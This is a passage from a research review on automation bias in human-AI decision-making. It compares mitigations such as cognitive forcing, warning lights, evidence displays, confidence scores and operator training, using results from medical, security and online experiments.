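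People who answered first grew less confident in their initial answers as the AI failed, even though those answers were as accurate as before. An AI that keeps contradicting doctors may make them doubt themselves before they doubt the AI. Only six of the 48 participants said without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, while 18 said so when asked directly.

People also tend to stick to a first answer even when the AI is right. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) describes five junior specialists who diagnosed patients alone and then saw an AI's suggestions. When the AI disagreed with a diagnosis they had got wrong, they corrected it 35% to 47% of the time.

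### Delays and advice on request

Asking people for a first answer is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick, habitual decisions so that people think harder. Checklists and diagnostic time-outs serve the same purpose in medicine and aviation (*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, 2026).

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) analysed results from 199 people recruited online. For each photograph of a meal, participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then choose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements, with figures for carbohydrate and flavour. For a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else.

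The researchers tested three forcing designs, in which people had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. In two ordinary designs, the suggestion and explanation appeared immediately, and one of these also showed a confidence score when the AI was unsure.

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice on which ingredient to replace | – | 64% | 48% |
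| Picked the right ingredient when the advice was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the right ingredient across all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance, but people with wrong advice still did much worse than people without AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies a cost when the advice was right. The AI was right in three-quarters of the meals, so accuracy on right advice must have been about 72% with the ordinary designs and 67% with forcing:

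(0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) ÷ 0.75 = 0.72

(0.57 − 0.25 × 0.27) ÷ 0.75 = 0.67

It was also easy to check the AI for mistakes, because anyone could compare its list of ingredients with the photograph. Extra time to think helps a doctor less when there is no such list to compare.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex. They also did better on wrong advice when they liked and trusted the system less. Buçinca and colleagues were concerned that forcing mainly benefits people who enjoy mental effort. When the advice was wrong, these people got the whole task right 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without it. The others got it right 6% of the time with forcing and 3% without it, a difference that could be chance. But the two groups improved by similar amounts at picking the ingredient.

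Later tests have been less encouraging. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. It also cites an experiment in which showing part of the AI's solution reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with giving no explanation, but showing the complete solution reduced it more. That fits the maze experiments, where people caught mistakes by following the whole route.

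A more basic weakness of advice on request is that people may not request it. Kostopoulou and colleagues cite a trial in which junior doctors looked at a diagnostic system's advice only about 2% of the time. Delays slow work in a busy queue. A 30-second wait on each of 1,000 alerts would add more than eight hours, and analysts might use the wait to work on another alert instead of thinking about the first.

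### A warning light beside the advice

Forcing slows down every decision, including the many where the AI is right. A warning signal can direct attention to the answers most likely to be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial of such a signal with 72 physicians trained in AI. They worked through six vignettes and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had inserted serious errors into the advice for three of the vignettes. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a numerical rating and a traffic light for each piece of advice.

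According to the trial's registry entry, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) were each to rate their confidence in the advice, and the average would determine the light's colour. The light would be red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green if all three models were completely confident. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90%, ratings of 95%, 95% and 60% would average 83% and turn the light red, while ratings of 95%, 95% and 85% would average 92% and turn it orange.

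Physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is an average over all six vignettes, so it doesn't show alone whether the gain came from the three with planted errors. If all of it did, the gain on those three was about 15 points. That gain would be smaller if the warnings made physicians more careful with every case, and larger if they also made physicians reject some good advice. The score also gives credit for listing evidence and choosing next steps, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean physicians accepted fewer wrong diagnoses.

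The physicians received the accuracy figure and the light together, so either could have caused the improvement. However, Schlicker and colleagues suspect that telling their participants the AI was 96% accurate in testing led them to trust it while it was failing.

The planted errors were probably easier to detect than a model's own. The researchers had written them into the advice, so GPT-5.1 was rating mistakes it hadn't made. A model may well rate its own mistakes highly, and other models trained on similar text may do the same. The light would then turn orange or green beside a wrong diagnosis.

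How much harm this does depends on how many errors the light catches. Suppose a doctor accepts half of the AI's wrong answers without a light. With one, the doctor accepts only 20% of wrong answers marked red, but 80% of the others, because orange and green seem reassuring. If *s* is the share of wrong answers that turn the light red, the doctor accepts:

0.2*s* + 0.8(1 − *s*) = 0.8 − 0.6*s*

In this invented example, a doctor working without the light accepts 50% of the AI's errors. A light that caught 80% of the errors would reduce that share to 32%, but one that caught 30% would raise it to 62%. The light has to catch more than half of the errors to be better than no light.

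### Evidence for and against instead of a verdict

In another approach, which Miller calls evaluative AI, the system gives evidence for and against each possible answer without recommending one, and the user chooses. For a breathless patient, it might list the findings that support or contradict pneumonia, a blood clot and heart failure. Explanations like this, which show why one answer fits better than another, are called contrastive.

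In *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI* (2025), Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza propose a design in which the doctor acts as a judge. Either one AI system argues for two different diagnoses, or two systems each argue for one. The researchers were still collecting data when they described the design.

Such a display demands a lot of the user. Suppose the AI's preferred diagnosis is right 80% of the time and its second choice 10% of the time. Doctors who found both arguments equally convincing and picked at random would be right 45% of the time. To match the 80% they would get by always accepting the AI's preferred diagnosis, they would have to pick correctly in 89% of the cases where one of the two was right (80 ÷ 90). In the other 10% of cases, both diagnoses are wrong, and a doctor who feels obliged to choose between them will be wrong too.

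The closest large test in medicine is the 2026 sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues. One group of physicians saw a single recommended plan, another saw two or three options to consider, and a third saw one to three options to avoid. The researchers expected the last two, looser forms of advice to make physicians reason for themselves. Physicians chose a top-rated plan 56.3% of the time with a single recommendation, 47.9% with options to consider and 42.9% with options to avoid. Only the gap between the single recommendation and the options to avoid was statistically clear, and no group clearly differed from physicians without AI (47.1%).

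Physicians who saw options to consider chose one of them 38.5% of the time, compared with 15.6% without AI, and were no more selective when the options were poor. One complained that it was "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence." Poor advice on which options to avoid could also mislead physicians. They chose the plans listed in it only 4.1% of the time, down from 15.5%, although some of those plans were good. But the AI had picked the options by predicted risk of death, so physicians saw much less than the balanced evidence Miller proposes. Smaller studies that presented evidence for and against each option have had better results, including the ten-clinician study in Din and colleagues' review.

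Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, studied how people use evidence when an AI also gives a verdict. They asked 208 people online to assess eight claims, including one about whether a windmill ever generates as much energy as it took to build. An AI judged each claim true or false, gave a certainty score, and was wrong about half of them. Participants could use its verdict or choose to do more research, and everyone could open two source documents on the same screen. One group saw no explanation, another saw reasons for the verdict, and a third saw reasons for the AI's certainty, such as a conflict between the documents.

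| | No explanation | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for the certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Opened all the documents | 83% | 57% | 55% |

Explanations made no clear difference to how often people used right or wrong verdicts, but people who saw them opened fewer documents. Participants named the evidence as a basis for 68% of their decisions, more than any other source. Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence helps people assess AI output and may prevent explanations from causing over-reliance. That is plausible, but every group had access, so the experiment can't show how much the evidence helped.

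The study shows that people will read evidence if it is easy to reach. Almost two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, whereas in earlier studies only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources. Participants also had up to five minutes per claim, which few clinicians or analysts could spare.

### Confidence scores

A confidence score helps people reject wrong advice only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. Warren and colleagues chose claims so that the AI's certainty was unrelated to whether its verdict was right. Participants still used the AI's verdict 62.6% of the time when certainty was above 50% and 46.5% when it was below. Low scores made them more cautious about both correct and incorrect verdicts, so an overconfident AI could presumably make people less cautious about both.

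Showing a more informative score with the AI's answer helped people in Bansal and colleagues' experiment with beer reviews, but adding a score to an explanation made no clear difference in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment.

People can also misunderstand what a score means. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust*, Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024) tested an AI system that finds lung nodules, small spots that may be cancer, on CT scans. A nodule labelled malignant with "high" confidence had a 38% chance of being cancer, while one labelled benign with "low" confidence had a 94% chance of being benign. The display showed these percentages beside the confidence levels. Without them, a radiologist could easily overestimate the chance of cancer in both cases.

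### Leaving out the explanation

If an explanation mainly makes wrong advice more persuasive, the easiest remedy is to leave it out. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, leaving out the explanation had no clear effect on reliance, and people read more of the evidence. The case for leaving out text is stronger in Kayser and colleagues' chest X-ray study, where relatively accurate text made people more likely to accept wrong findings. In the large mazes, however, showing only the prediction would have removed the highlighted route that let people catch wrong answers.

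Ewals and colleagues compared the lung system with and without a list of each nodule's features, such as its size and margin. Twenty radiologists each read seven scans alone and then saw the AI's findings. The list did not clearly affect how many assessments they changed, though radiologists who saw the list came to trust the system less. All the patients had lung cancer, and each group had only ten radiologists, so the experiment is weak evidence about wrong advice.

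Hiding the explanation until the user asks for it is a compromise. Rajhans's most accurate display did this, but its effect on how users respond to wrong advice is unknown.

### Moving the alert threshold

Of these choices, only making people search for themselves first does much about problems the AI fails to flag, such as the cancers the mammogram tool missed. Developers can make a system flag more problems by lowering the threshold, the score at which it raises an alert. This changes which mistakes the AI makes, so people may respond to its alerts differently.

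In the earlier example, 120 of 1,000 reported emails were malicious, and the assistant caught 96 of them with 24 false alarms. If a lower threshold let it catch 114 with 200 false alarms, it would wrongly clear 6 malicious emails instead of 24. If analysts reviewed the cleared emails and missed 46% of the malicious ones, as in Bono's trial, they would miss about 3 malicious emails instead of 11.

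However, only 36% of the assistant's warnings would now be right, down from 80%. If the false alarms made analysts dismiss 8% of the correct warnings, up from none, they would miss another 9 attacks, cancelling out the gain. Target's security staff ignored a correct warning in 2013, so this risk is real, but a company would have to measure how large it is using its own alerts.

### Teaching people how the AI fails

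In Skitka's study, teaching students about automation errors reduced only their errors of commission. Training can also cover how a particular tool fails. Ewals and colleagues gave radiologists a tutorial with three example scans that showed obvious cancers, false alarms and missed nodules. Half of the radiologists also answered questions about what to expect from the AI and received feedback.

Both tutorials improved radiologists' understanding of the system. The questions made no clear difference to how often the radiologists later changed their assessments. Every group received a tutorial, so the effect of the training on their decisions is unknown. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, flawed advice misled physicians even after a 20-hour course, so general training is not enough by itself.

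### The choices compared

These results come from different tasks and different kinds of error, so the sizes of the effects aren't directly comparable.

| Choice | Effect on wrong advice | Effect on right advice | People tested | Field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding before seeing the AI | No benefit: 48% followed it, compared with 35% when the AI came first | Not clear: 82% overall score, compared with 85% when the AI came first | 48 physicians and students; 70 clinicians | Medicine |
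| Early list of possible diagnoses | Not tested | 69% correct, compared with 63% without a list | 297 GPs | Medicine |
| Cognitive forcing | 48% followed it, compared with 64% | About 5 points less accurate | 199 people online | Neither |
| Warning light and accuracy figure | Not separated: 7.6 points higher overall | Not separated | 72 AI-trained physicians | Medicine |
| Several options instead of one plan | Physicians favoured the listed options even when they were poor | Not separated: 47.9% top-rated plans overall, compared with 56.3% with one plan | 228 critical care physicians | Medicine |
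| Evidence beside the verdict | Not isolated, because everyone had it | Not isolated | 208 people online | Neither |
| Low certainty score instead of a high one | Less use of the AI overall (46.5%, compared with 62.6%) | Not separated | 208 people online | Neither |
| No explanation | No clear difference in fact-checking; less agreement than with accurate text on X-rays | No clear difference in fact-checking | 208 people online; 85 doctors and medical students | Neither; medicine |
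| Explanation on request | Not separated: 82% accuracy overall, compared with 65% | Not separated | 12 analysts and 12 students | Security |
| Lower alert threshold | Fewer wrong all-clears, more false alarms (calculated) | Analysts may dismiss more correct warnings | None | Neither |
| Training on automation errors | 2.59 of 6 wrong instructions followed, compared with 3.84 | Not separated | 144 students | Neither |
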